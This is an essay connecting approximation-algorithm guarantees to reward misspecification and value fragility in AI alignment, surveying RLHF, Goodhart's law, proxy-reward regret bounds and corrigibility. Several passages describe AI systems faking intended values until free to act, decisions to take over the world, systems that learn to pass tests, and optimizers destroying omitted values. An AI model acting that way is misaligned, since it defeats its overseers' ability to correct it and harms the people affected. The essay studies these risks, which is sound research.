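# Approximation guarantees and how close to correct an AI's values must be

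## Approximation ratios, reward functions and regret

An approximation guarantee is a proof that a method's answer will never fall short of the best possible answer by more than a stated amount. Computer scientists devised such guarantees for problems in which finding the best answer takes impractically long, as it often does in routing vehicles, scheduling jobs or choosing sites for facilities. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users want, involves a different kind of shortfall. Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour with a reward function, and the scores rarely match exactly what people want. A system may then become very good at earning high scores from a slightly wrong reward function. The worst-case loss from this could be small or nearly total, and some of the theorems about its size closely resemble approximation guarantees.

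### Approximation ratios

Feige's *Approximation Thresholds for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* defines an algorithm's approximation ratio as the worst-case ratio between the value of the solution it finds and the value of the optimal solution. For maximization problems, the ratio lies between 0 and 1. O'Donnell and Shahaf (2008), in *Definitions; greedy algorithm for Set-Cover & Max-Coverage*, require the bound on this ratio to hold for all inputs. An algorithm that comes within 1% of the optimum on a million inputs but reaches only half of it on one other has a ratio no better than 0.5.

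The maximum coverage problem is a standard example. Suppose a city can afford to open k clinics and wants to serve as many households as possible. It has a list of possible sites, each of which would serve a known set of households. With 100 sites and 10 clinics there are about 17 trillion combinations, and larger cases have too many to check one by one. The greedy algorithm avoids this search by first opening the site that serves the most households, then repeatedly opening the site that adds the most households not yet served, until it has opened k.

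A greedy algorithm can miss the best solution. Suppose there are three possible sites for two clinics that will serve 100 households. Site B would serve 50 households, site C would serve the other 50, and site A, in the middle, would serve 26 from each group, or 52 in total. The algorithm opens A first because it serves the most households. Either remaining site then adds 24, for a total of 76, whereas B and C together would have served all 100.

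*Covering Problems* (Chekuri, 2018) gives a short proof of how much the greedy algorithm can lose. Suppose the best k sites would serve OPT households and the greedy algorithm has so far served y. The best k sites reach at least OPT − y households that the algorithm has not, so at least one of those sites reaches at least (OPT − y)/k of them. The algorithm picks the site that adds the most households, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times OPT, which is never more than OPT/e, where e is about 2.718. The greedy algorithm therefore always serves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%. (For two clinics, 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k gives 75%, just below the 76% in the example.) The proof bounds the distance to the best solution without finding that solution or its value, which is much of the idea's appeal to anyone who doubts that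 a perfect objective for an AI system will ever be available.

No fast algorithm is likely to do better. Hardness of approximation is the branch of complexity theory that proves limits on the ratios fast algorithms can reach, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Feige showed that beating 1 − 1/e for maximum coverage by any fixed margin is NP-hard. The proof uses a fast procedure that turns a logical formula into a coverage problem. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, then k sets cover everything, and if none does, any k sets leave roughly 1/e of the elements uncovered. An algorithm with a better ratio could tell these cases apart and so decide whether the formula is satisfiable. A fast method for that would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

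Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Most researchers believe that it does not, but nobody had proved this when Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, described a public attempt by a group of AI agents on 25 November. Three days later Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, still treated a solution as hypothetical. Hardness results of this kind still depend on the unproved assumption that no such method exists.

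Approximation ratios vary widely between problems. For the problem of satisfying as many three-part logical clauses as possible, Feige gives a threshold of 7/8, which a random assignment already reaches on average when the three parts of every clause are distinct. A fast algorithm can find a tour of points in the plane whose length is within any fixed percentage of the shortest. For the problem of finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network of n points, choosing a single point guarantees 1/n of the optimum, and O'Donnell and Shahaf list a theorem that guaranteeing substantially more is NP-hard. Whether a nearly optimal answer is easier to get than an optimal one therefore depends on the structure of the problem, and one should expect the same of any guarantee about AI systems.

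### States, policies and rewards

Most of the work on flawed objectives uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, introduces it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each time step the thermostat observes a state (the temperature) and takes an action (heater on or off). Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The physics of the room determines the next state. The reward function pays 1 when the temperature is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for only γ^t of its face value. The expected discounted total is the return of the policy:

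$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The best achievable return is J*, and the regret of a policy π is J* − J(π). With γ = 0.9 and no end date, a thermostat that never leaves the comfortable band earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy with a return of 7 has a regret of 3 and achieves 0.7 of the optimum.

A policy's occupancy measure is how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. The policy's return is the sum of these occupancies, each weighted by the reward for that state and action. The thermostat's occupancies total 10, and the policy with a return of 7 has 7 of that total in the band. The policy determines only the occupancies and the reward function determines only the weights, so one can calculate the return of the same behaviour under a different reward function.

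So far we have assumed that the reward is correct. Now suppose that the people in the room sit by the window, while the sensor hangs next to the heater. Their true reward, the function that scores outcomes as they would want them scored, depends on the temperature at the window. The thermostat optimizes a proxy reward, which depends on the sensor. In mild weather the two rewards agree almost all the time. In a long frost the sensor may read 70°F while the window seat is at 60°F, and a policy that holds the reading steady then earns a proxy return of 10 and a true return of 0. If more heating would have kept the seat warm throughout, the regret is 10, because regret here always refers to the true reward. Any such difference between the proxy and the true reward is called misspecification.

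The same problem arises with language models, even on tasks where success looks easy to check. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out that rewards for solving mathematics problems usually ignore the intermediate steps, and that rewards for writing code rely on unit tests, which are never complete.

### Rewards learned from human comparisons

Helpfulness and tact have no unit tests at all. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore learn a reward function from people's choices. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, fit a reward model to the choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose methods went into ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage.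 (A related approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from observed behaviour.)

Scores and choices need some link between them, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a person prefers answer i is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, because only differences matter, so comparisons alone cannot determine a zero point. The model also assumes that each answer has a single underlying strength and that choices are noisy readings of it. People who disagree with one another,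 or who reward confidence over accuracy, do not fit that description well. The comparisons also cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers. These limits help explain why Lambert regards the learned reward as a proxy at best.

RLHF differs from the thermostat in another way. The thermostat begins with random behaviour, whereas a language model begins as a capable pretrained model, and training can spoil it. Developers treat the starting model as a reference policy and penalize departures from it. The standard measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained policy π and the reference policy assign to each answer y:

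$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries, the divergence is about 6.9. KL divergence is not strictly a distance, because exchanging the two policies changes the number (0.37 becomes 0.51 in the two-answer case), though practitioners often call it one. Training then maximizes the expected proxy reward minus β times the divergence. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small β lets it move further away to increase the reward. KL divergence is therefore also a common measure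 of optimization pressure, meaning how far the search for high proxy reward has moved behaviour away from the reference policy.

### Imperfect search and the wrong objective

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Whoever is rewarded on the measure will find ways to raise it without raising what it stood for, and the correlation between the two breaks down. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who gave a version of it in a 1975 article on British monetary policy.

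*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the geometry of occupancy measures to explain why the effect occurs. The occupancy measures possible in a given environment fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and usually many dimensions. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in which return rises fastest. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, early steps towards a higher proxy return also raise the true return. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope and can gain more proxy return only by moving along it, which may lower the true return. Harder optimization makes this more likely.

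This can't happen to the city with its clinics. It had the right objective and failed only to find the best pair of sites, so a better search could only help. O'Donnell and Shahaf's definition of an optimization problem requires that the value of a proposed solution be fast to compute. The planner can count the households that any two sites would serve, but the problem is hard because there are so many pairs, triples and larger combinations to compare.

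Suppose the city has a computer powerful enough to try every combination of sites, but its register of addresses is ten years out of date. The computer finds the sites that serve the most registered addresses, so its approximation ratio on the register is 1, but it may still leave whole new districts without a clinic. Even a practical proof that P equals NP would not help, because it would not correct the register. A better search might actually do harm if the combinations that score highest are the ones whose scores are most inflated by the register's errors.

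Classical approximation ratios apply to imperfect optimization of the right objective. Alignment is mostly concerned with competent optimization of the wrong one, where nobody can compute the true value of an arbitrary policy. Worst-case ratios can still be useful when the objective is only partly known. In voting theory, for example, a ratio called distortion measures the loss from knowing how people rank the options but not how much they care. But a theorem about greedy algorithms doesn't carry over to flawed rewards just because both kinds of analysis can produce a number like 0.63.

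A guarantee of the second sort must start from an assumption about how close the proxy is to the true reward. Closeness can mean the largest gap between them anywhere (uniform error) or the expected gap over some set of situations, typically the training data (average error). Either measure may be too coarse. Shang and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of language-model training, that errors on answers the initial policy hardly ever gives have a negligible effect over a limited period of training. They also prove that scoring a mediocre answer too low can speed up progress, because training might otherwise stall around that answer.

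Researchers disagree about how much true reward a system can lose by optimizing a proxy within some distance of the true reward. Some conclude that small errors in the proxy cause only small losses, others that they can cause the loss of nearly all the true reward, and others that the loss depends on how hard the system optimizes.

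## The view that small errors in values cost little

The best reason to think that small errors in values do little harm is a theorem about proxy rewards. If a proxy reward is within ε of the true reward in every situation, a system that optimizes the proxy perfectly loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of discounted true reward, where γ is the discount factor. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves this for agents that can rewrite their own code, but the same argument applies to agents that can't.

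### The basic bound

Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the proxy, and assume that the uniform error is at most ε:

$$|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Take any policy π and score its behaviour twice, once with each reward. The behaviour is the same both times, so the two returns can differ only because the scores do. The step at time t adds at most γ^t ε to the difference, and 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

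$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Now let π* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the policy with the highest proxy return. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The middle inequality holds because no policy scores higher than π̂ on the proxy, and the other two follow from applying the previous step to π̂ and π*. The factor of 2 arises because the proxy value may be too high for π̂ and too low for the best policy, π*, at the same time.

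If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy's return can exceed 100. With ε = 0.01, the regret is at most 2. Raising γ to 0.999 raises this bound to 20, but it also raises the maximum return to 1,000, so the bound is still 2% of the maximum. If the optimization is imperfect and finds a policy whose proxy return is within δ of the best, the regret is at most δ + 2ε/(1 − γ).

An example with two actions shows that the bound is tight. Action A has a true reward of 1 and action B a true reward of 1 − 2ε, while the proxy gives both 1 − ε, so each score is off by exactly ε. Because the proxy rewards are equal, the system may choose B at every step and lose 2ε each time. With the numbers above, it earns 98 instead of 100. If B's true and proxy rewards are both slightly higher, the proxy ranks B above A, so the loss no longer depends on how the system breaks ties and is only slightly smaller.

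Errors without any pattern do not necessarily cancel out. Tětek and colleagues test this by letting a coin flip move each score up or down by ε, with scores capped at 1. A quarter of the time, A's score goes down and B's goes up, and the two tie. If the system picks B whenever they tie, it loses ε/2 per step on average, or 0.5 out of 100. That is a quarter of the worst-case loss, so the bound does not depend on errors being chosen to harm the system.

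Reward errors look mild compared with other faults. An agent that optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong rewards does not get worse over time, even if it can rewrite itself, because it makes only changes that score well under its nearly correct rewards. An agent with the right rewards that chooses slightly imperfectly can get much worse. A loss of δ at step t lowers the initial return by only γ^(t−1) δ, so late losses look small from the start. With γ = 0.99, an agent whose initial return is only 1% below the best possible could, after about 460 steps, be losing everything it could still achieve.

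Small errors about how the world works can also greatly reduce an agent's return. In another example from the same paper, one bad observation ends all later reward. A safe action never leads to it and a risky action leads to it 2% of the time, but the agent believes that both carry a 1% risk. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, yet an agent that always takes the risky action loses about two thirds of the achievable return. A reward error of 0.01 can't compound like this. If the world is worth 0 after the bad observation, a proxy within 0.01 of the truth values it at 0.01 at most, so the agent has nearly as much reason to avoid that outcome as it should.

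This argument depends on the proxy being close to the true reward in every state, including states that nobody has seen and that the system may reach only because the proxy scores them highly. The thermostat with its sensor next to the heater doesn't meet this condition, because in a long frost its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The uniform error is therefore 1, even if the average error in ordinary weather is low. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 20, twice the highest return available.

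Testing also cannot easily establish that an AI's values are close to correct in every situation. In *Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, Krueger imagines a robot that has learned to fold towels well but has a 1 in 100 million chance, each second, of deciding to take over the world. It would have about a 73% chance of passing a year of continuous tests, but on average it would decide to take over after about three years. With a thousand such robots in use, the first of them would decide to do so after a little over a day on average.

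### Proportional errors

A loss of 2 is small out of 100, but if the best policy can earn only 3, it is most of what was available. One can get a guarantee in the form of a ratio by assuming a proportional error instead. Let f(S) be the true value of a solution S, never negative, and let F(S) be its proxy value. Suppose that for some ε below 1 every solution satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,f(S) \;\le\; F(S) \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,f(S)$$

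Suppose also that an algorithm finds a solution S with at least a fraction α of the best proxy value. If S* is the solution with the highest true value, then

$$f(S) \;\ge\; \frac{F(S)}{1+\varepsilon} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha\,F(S^*)}{1+\varepsilon} \;\ge\; \alpha\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,f(S^*)$$

The proof works as before. The proxy may overestimate the chosen solution's value by a factor of 1 + ε and underestimate the best solution's value by a factor of 1 − ε, and the search loses a factor of α. With exact search and a 10% error, the chosen solution's true value is at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the optimum.

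This rule extends classical approximation ratios to flawed objectives. Suppose the city choosing clinic sites has a register that counts, to within 10%, the households served by any combination of sites. The greedy algorithm reaches at least 63% of the best total according to the register, and so at least 52% of the best true total. The table gives the guarantee for other error sizes.

| Proportional error ε | Exact search (α = 1) | Greedy search (α ≈ 0.63) |
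|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

At a 10% error, exact search would raise the city's guarantee to 0.82, while a perfect register would raise it only to 0.63. At a 50% error, the perfect register would raise it more.

The proportional condition is even more demanding than the additive one. If the register omits a new district, a pair of sites there has a proxy value of zero however many households it would serve, and no ε below 1 satisfies the condition. A proportional error is also meaningful only if the scale has a meaningful zero. Tětek and colleagues do not define a relative error for rewards, because it would have to be measured against a default of "doing nothing", which their model lacks. Rewards learned from human comparisons have no fixed zero either. In a task without an end date, the additive bound does not require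 one, because adding a constant to every proxy score does not change how policies rank. One can therefore choose the constant that makes ε smallest before applying the theorem.

### Are learned values close enough?

Neither theorem helps much if AI systems learn values far from the right ones. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by values missing even one important part would be almost worthless. The researcher Katja Grace questioned this in a 2019 essay and set out her doubts more fully in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022).

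In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a description of human values leaves out boredom, and the result is a future that repeats a single perfect moment. Grace answers that this shows only what happens when a whole component is missing. People make that kind of mistake when they write a list from memory, as a child drawing a face may forget the nose, but systems that learn from a lot of data make other kinds. By 2022 image generators rarely produced misshapen faces, let alone faces without noses. She adds that she doesn't know how to describe a slight error in values that would be catastrophic, and asks whether it would be a slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction and too little on joy.

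Grace also argues that human values cover a region. People have different values, and many of those differences would probably survive any amount of reflection. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A future decided by an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than one decided by other people. Incentives can restrain some AIs whose values fall outside the region, much as the law keeps some quite nasty people harmless, though Grace thinks this works less well for very capable systems. On her account, imperfect alignment does not by itself imply disaster. The outcome depends on whether the system's values are too far off, and nobody knows how far that is.

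Grace expects an AI's values to be close to the intended ones and to get closer as training data grows, with one large exception. A system that understands its situation might pretend to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own. Its real values could then be almost anything, and no amount of data would bring them closer to the intended ones.

Knowing that an AI's values fall within the human range is also less reassuring than it sounds, because two sets of human values can have a large uniform error between them. The wiki page *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values*, from the research group AI Impacts, includes a reply that compares two kinds of utilitarian. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and move in the same circles,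 but with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and a negative utilitarian would prefer it empty. Grace herself allows that a future run on someone else's values might be a huge loss by one's own.

The face example also has a weakness, because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest. People who replied to the 2019 essay suggested a better test, which is to check whether the image that a classifier rates as most catlike looks like a cat. When researchers adjust an image to activate part of a recognition network as strongly as possible, without further constraints, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns. Realistic faces are evidence of a low average error, but the theorem also requires a low error at the extremes.

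Much of that discussion was about what "close" means. Two descriptions of a good future may seem almost identical to a person and be far apart in a network's internal representation, or the reverse. Some participants thought that machine learning would solve this because it is good at learning which things are alike. Others replied that networks learn similarities that are useful for prediction, which may not be the ones people care about, and that nobody could check whether they were. Grace's defenders were forecasting what would probably happen, whereas her critics wanted the sort of assurance an engineer needs before building the longest bridge in the world. Her arguments give substantial support to such a forecast, but they do not provide a value of ε to put into the bound.

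A later review of the exchange concluded that the question "is value fragile?" was underspecified. Fragility measures how much worse the outcome becomes when a system's values change in a particular way and everything else stays the same. The same flawed values might do little damage in a system that optimizes mildly and a great deal in one that maximizes without restraint.

In a toy model from the discussion of that review, a smooth measure of true value falls by about ½λd² near the best possible outcome, where d is the distance moved in some direction and λ is the curvature in that direction. Moving 0.1 lowers the value by 0.005 if λ is 1, and by 5 if λ is 1,000. A small error therefore does little harm in directions that people care little about and much more in others, and knowing the size of an error isn't enough to determine its direction. The model is crude and applies only close to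 the optimum.

Grace's 2019 essay also gave a reason for optimism that does not require the initial values to be very good. Unless an AI system takes over suddenly, people can keep adjusting it, limit its role and build replacements. Companies and political movements also have aims that diverge from what most people want, and law and social pressure keep their behavior roughly in line with it. On this view, the outcome depends on whether correction keeps pace with the growing influence of AI.

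### Errors that correct themselves

Correction would be much easier if the AI system helped with it. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls a system "corrigible" if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control. He argues that such systems have a broad basin of attraction. In mathematics, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place, just as rain falling anywhere in a valley runs into the same river.

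Most agents would want their successors to share their own preferences, so a distortion in an agent's values would persist across generations. A corrigible agent instead wants successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows the overseer would want that approximation improved. Many starting points therefore lead towards the same result, and designers only have to get "close enough" for the agent to be corrigible. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal.

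The basic bound treats the error as fixed, but here it shrinks with each revision. If every revision removed half of the remaining error, for example, less than a thousandth of the initial error would be left after ten revisions. The initial error could therefore be much larger than the bound allows, as long as the system remained willing to accept correction. Krueger counts a similar case as a benign partial success, in which the AI's picture of human values has gaps but the AI accepts correction and acts sensibly where it is unsure.

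Christiano argues that this willingness should be easier to get right than the rest of human values, because nobody needs a precise model of human preferences to predict that people want a machine to stop when they press the off switch, or that they don't want it to lie to them. An agent considering an action because it would mislead the overseer should have little trouble predicting that the overseer would object, since predicting this is easier than devising the deception. More capable systems should also be better at such predictions, so success in today's systems would be evidence that their successors will succeed too.

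Christiano's argument is about agents that act on the overseer's short-term preferences, which include the preference for an agent that people can correct. It doesn't extend to an agent that has long-term goals of its own and accepts correction only because doing so serves them. If its goals differed even slightly from the overseer's, he writes, the two would become adversaries and corrigibility would fail completely. He also concedes that an agent that learns to be corrigible can fail in unfamiliar conditions, like any other learned system.

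Dearnaley (2024), in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, tries to work out how large the basin is by listing what an AI would need to correct itself. The AI must be willing to change how it ranks outcomes. An agent that judges a proposed new ranking by its present one will always reject the new one, so the AI needs some standard outside the ranking. Each new version must also keep the same willingness to change.

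The AI must also care what people want, not just understand it, and Dearnaley accepts that the AI has to be roughly aligned on this point from the start. Finally, the revisions have to make progress overall without ever leaving the basin. He regards that as a large research project in both AI engineering and the study of human values, so an AI too weak to contribute to research would meet this requirement only if people did the work.

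Dearnaley then sets out a 23-step argument that he hopes would persuade an AI to take part. The crucial step is that a made object gets its purpose from its makers, so an AI should want what they intended, or would have intended if they had made no mistakes. An AI could follow every step and not be persuaded if it did not already care about its makers' intentions. Dearnaley's own example is an AI that wants others to treat it as a living being with interests of its own. He thinks that training on human writing could easily produce such an AI by default, and that it would almost certainly be outside the basin.

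Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, asks whether the argument extends from corrigibility to human values. One respondent suggested that the basin might be wide in some directions and very thin in others. A system that looked for errors in its own reasoning could remove most of them and still go wrong if it was mistaken about what counts as an error.

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, accepts that repeated correction works for visible faults but doubts that it fixes the important ones. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new design only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon expose leaks and poor handling but can't reproduce the storm, so the builders have to calculate the stresses in advance. The storm corresponds to the period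 after an AI has helped run a series of large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals.

Developers can train away bad behaviour when they see it, but Gillen argues that they often cannot tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the system to pass the test. A well-meaning AI would not help much, because it would also be guessing how it would behave in conditions it had never met. He concludes that this route is almost certain to fail. His evidence does not support so strong a forecast. It consists mainly of imagining flaws that no available test would detect, and he admits that this can exaggerate the danger. His objection to relying on the basin as a guarantee does not depend on the forecast. If half of a system's initial error shows up only in conditions that nobody can test, then halving the rest ten times still leaves just over half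 of the total.

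## The view that small errors in values can cost nearly everything

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argues that an error that survives every round of correction could destroy almost everything worth having. He says any future will be nearly worthless unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail, including what he calls metamorals, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. Human values have many dimensions, and he thinks there is more than one whose loss alone would make the future nearly worthless. He doesn't claim that every flaw would do so.

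### A single missing value

Boredom, which Grace discusses, is one of Yudkowsky's three examples. The second is a mind that wants the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether those feelings are about anything real. It would feel as if it had made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing any of these things. The third mind makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so it fills the universe with achievements that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

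Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not lead a machine to see endless repetition as pointless and change its goals. A mind needs some standard to judge a goal pointless, and humans have one by which repetition is pointless only because their brains happened to evolve that way. Most agents that maximize something would explore only as long as exploring helped, then repeat the best option they had found. He also denies being prejudiced against alien minds. He would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings pursuing projects he could never understand, but he thinks such a galaxy will come about only if some powerful agent wants it, and an AI that wants only paperclips has no reason to build one.

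These replies make it plausible that a value will go unfulfilled if no powerful agent holds it. They don't answer Grace's later objection, because each of the three minds lacks a whole component of human values. Yudkowsky says the essay's conclusion rests on about three quarters of his earlier posts.

### What "slightly different" means

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes a claim by Yudkowsky about small distortions. Suppose an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes up 1,000 bytes. Yudkowsky expects that as one begins to alter the description, the value of what an AI builds from it will fall rapidly. Whether the value falls rapidly depends on how the description works. Changing one byte of a compressed file can garble everything after it, while changing one byte of an uncompressed photograph alters a single dot. Nobody knows which a learned set of values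 resembles more.

Carlsmith says the nearest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart, a variant of Goodhart's law. Over familiar outcomes, a slightly wrong utility function is correlated with the true one, so a good score on one is evidence of a good score on the other. But a powerful optimizer searches a much larger space of outcomes, and somewhere in that space the correlation breaks down. Once it has, an outcome's getting the highest possible score on the wrong function is no evidence about its true value. We should then expect that outcome to be about as good as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter and energy is worth very little to anyone.

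He does not consider this airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The argument fails if the uniform error is small compared with what is at stake, so it needs two functions with a low average error but a high uniform error. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree partly about whether a "slight" difference means a low average error or a low uniform error.

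Fragility is also separate from divergence on reflection, Grace's point that thinking longer can lead to different conclusions. Reflection determines how far apart two sets of values end up, and fragility is how much that difference matters once somebody optimizes hard for one of them. Either can occur without the other. People with very different opinions might all reach the same conclusions after enough thought, even if the slightest difference would have been ruinous. Or they might disagree forever, yet each be quite happy in the others' ideal world. Christiano's basin of attraction is an argument that errors will shrink, but it includes no estimate of how much would be lost to the errors that remain.

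Carlsmith points out that an argument this general also applies between humans. Some of his friends would accept an eternity of the same perfect experience, or a life of bliss in a simulation, and Yudkowsky's examples treat both futures as worthless. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might define the best pleasure slightly differently, and then see little value in one another's perfect universe. Anyone who takes extremal Goodhart seriously therefore has to explain why it doesn't apply to differences between people, or conclude that nobody can trust anyone else with unlimited power. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximizer. He adds that much of the danger comes from imagining any single agent in total control, whatever its values.

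### Leaving out something people care about

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that if a system optimizes a function that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those others. Carlsmith quotes this remark and thinks it falls well short of establishing fragility. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes the argument precise enough to show what follows from it.

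In their model, a state of the world s is a list of L attributes, and people value all of them, so the true utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives a robot a proxy that increases with some attributes and ignores at least one. The robot then changes the world gradually, always through possible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest one available.

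The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. To prove this, suppose some omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy score, so the state could not have been final.

This result may not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note. In their example, a system ranks posts for users, and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that these two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, so that true utility is 16, and that no attribute can fall below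 zero. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, true utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy score keeps rising after that, until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. True utility is then about 14.1, which is less than the 16 it started at but still 71% of the maximum.

The value lost by omitting an attribute therefore depends on how the attributes combine. If true utility were the product of the four attributes, the best state would be worth 625 and the final state nothing. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that the value of the future may resemble a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors has an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.02. If five factors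 vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, their expected product is about 0.03, and the product reaches 0.48 only about once in a thousand cases.

In the same model, small errors do fairly little damage when there are few factors. Five factors at 0.95 multiply to 0.77, whereas fifty multiply to 0.08. Nearly total loss requires either one factor close to zero, as with Yudkowsky's missing component, or a very large number of slight shortfalls. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a range of moral theories and conclude that on most plausible ones, only a narrow set of futures achieves even half of the feasible value. In a sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they warn against inferring that such futures are unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. This comparison is less reassuring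 if the system steering toward the future has the wrong goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that losses can also be unlimited when utility is a sum, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Their condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. They prove that this condition holds if and only if optimizing every incomplete proxy for long enough brings true utility below any given level, as long as the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough.

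Diminishing returns are a common way to meet the condition. Suppose two attributes, x and y, can add up to at most 10, and true utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y). An even split gives a utility of about −0.01. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x will keep moving resources from y to x. By the time x is 15 and y is −5, people have gained less than 0.01 in utility from x and lost about 148 from y. If true utility were x + y, the same shift would have left utility unchanged, because x gained as much as y lost.

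The model assumes that every good thing uses up resources that another could have had. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper in 2020, complained that the result depends heavily on this kind of assumption and that the paper barely discusses it. The complaint seems fair, because many things people want from an AI, such as truthful answers and working code, don't obviously compete, and improving one may improve the other. The theorem applies to an omitted value only when a system can raise its score by giving up some of that value.

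Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. The second is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. Replacement alone gives no guarantee, because a robot might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. In the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as far as the proxy gains require.

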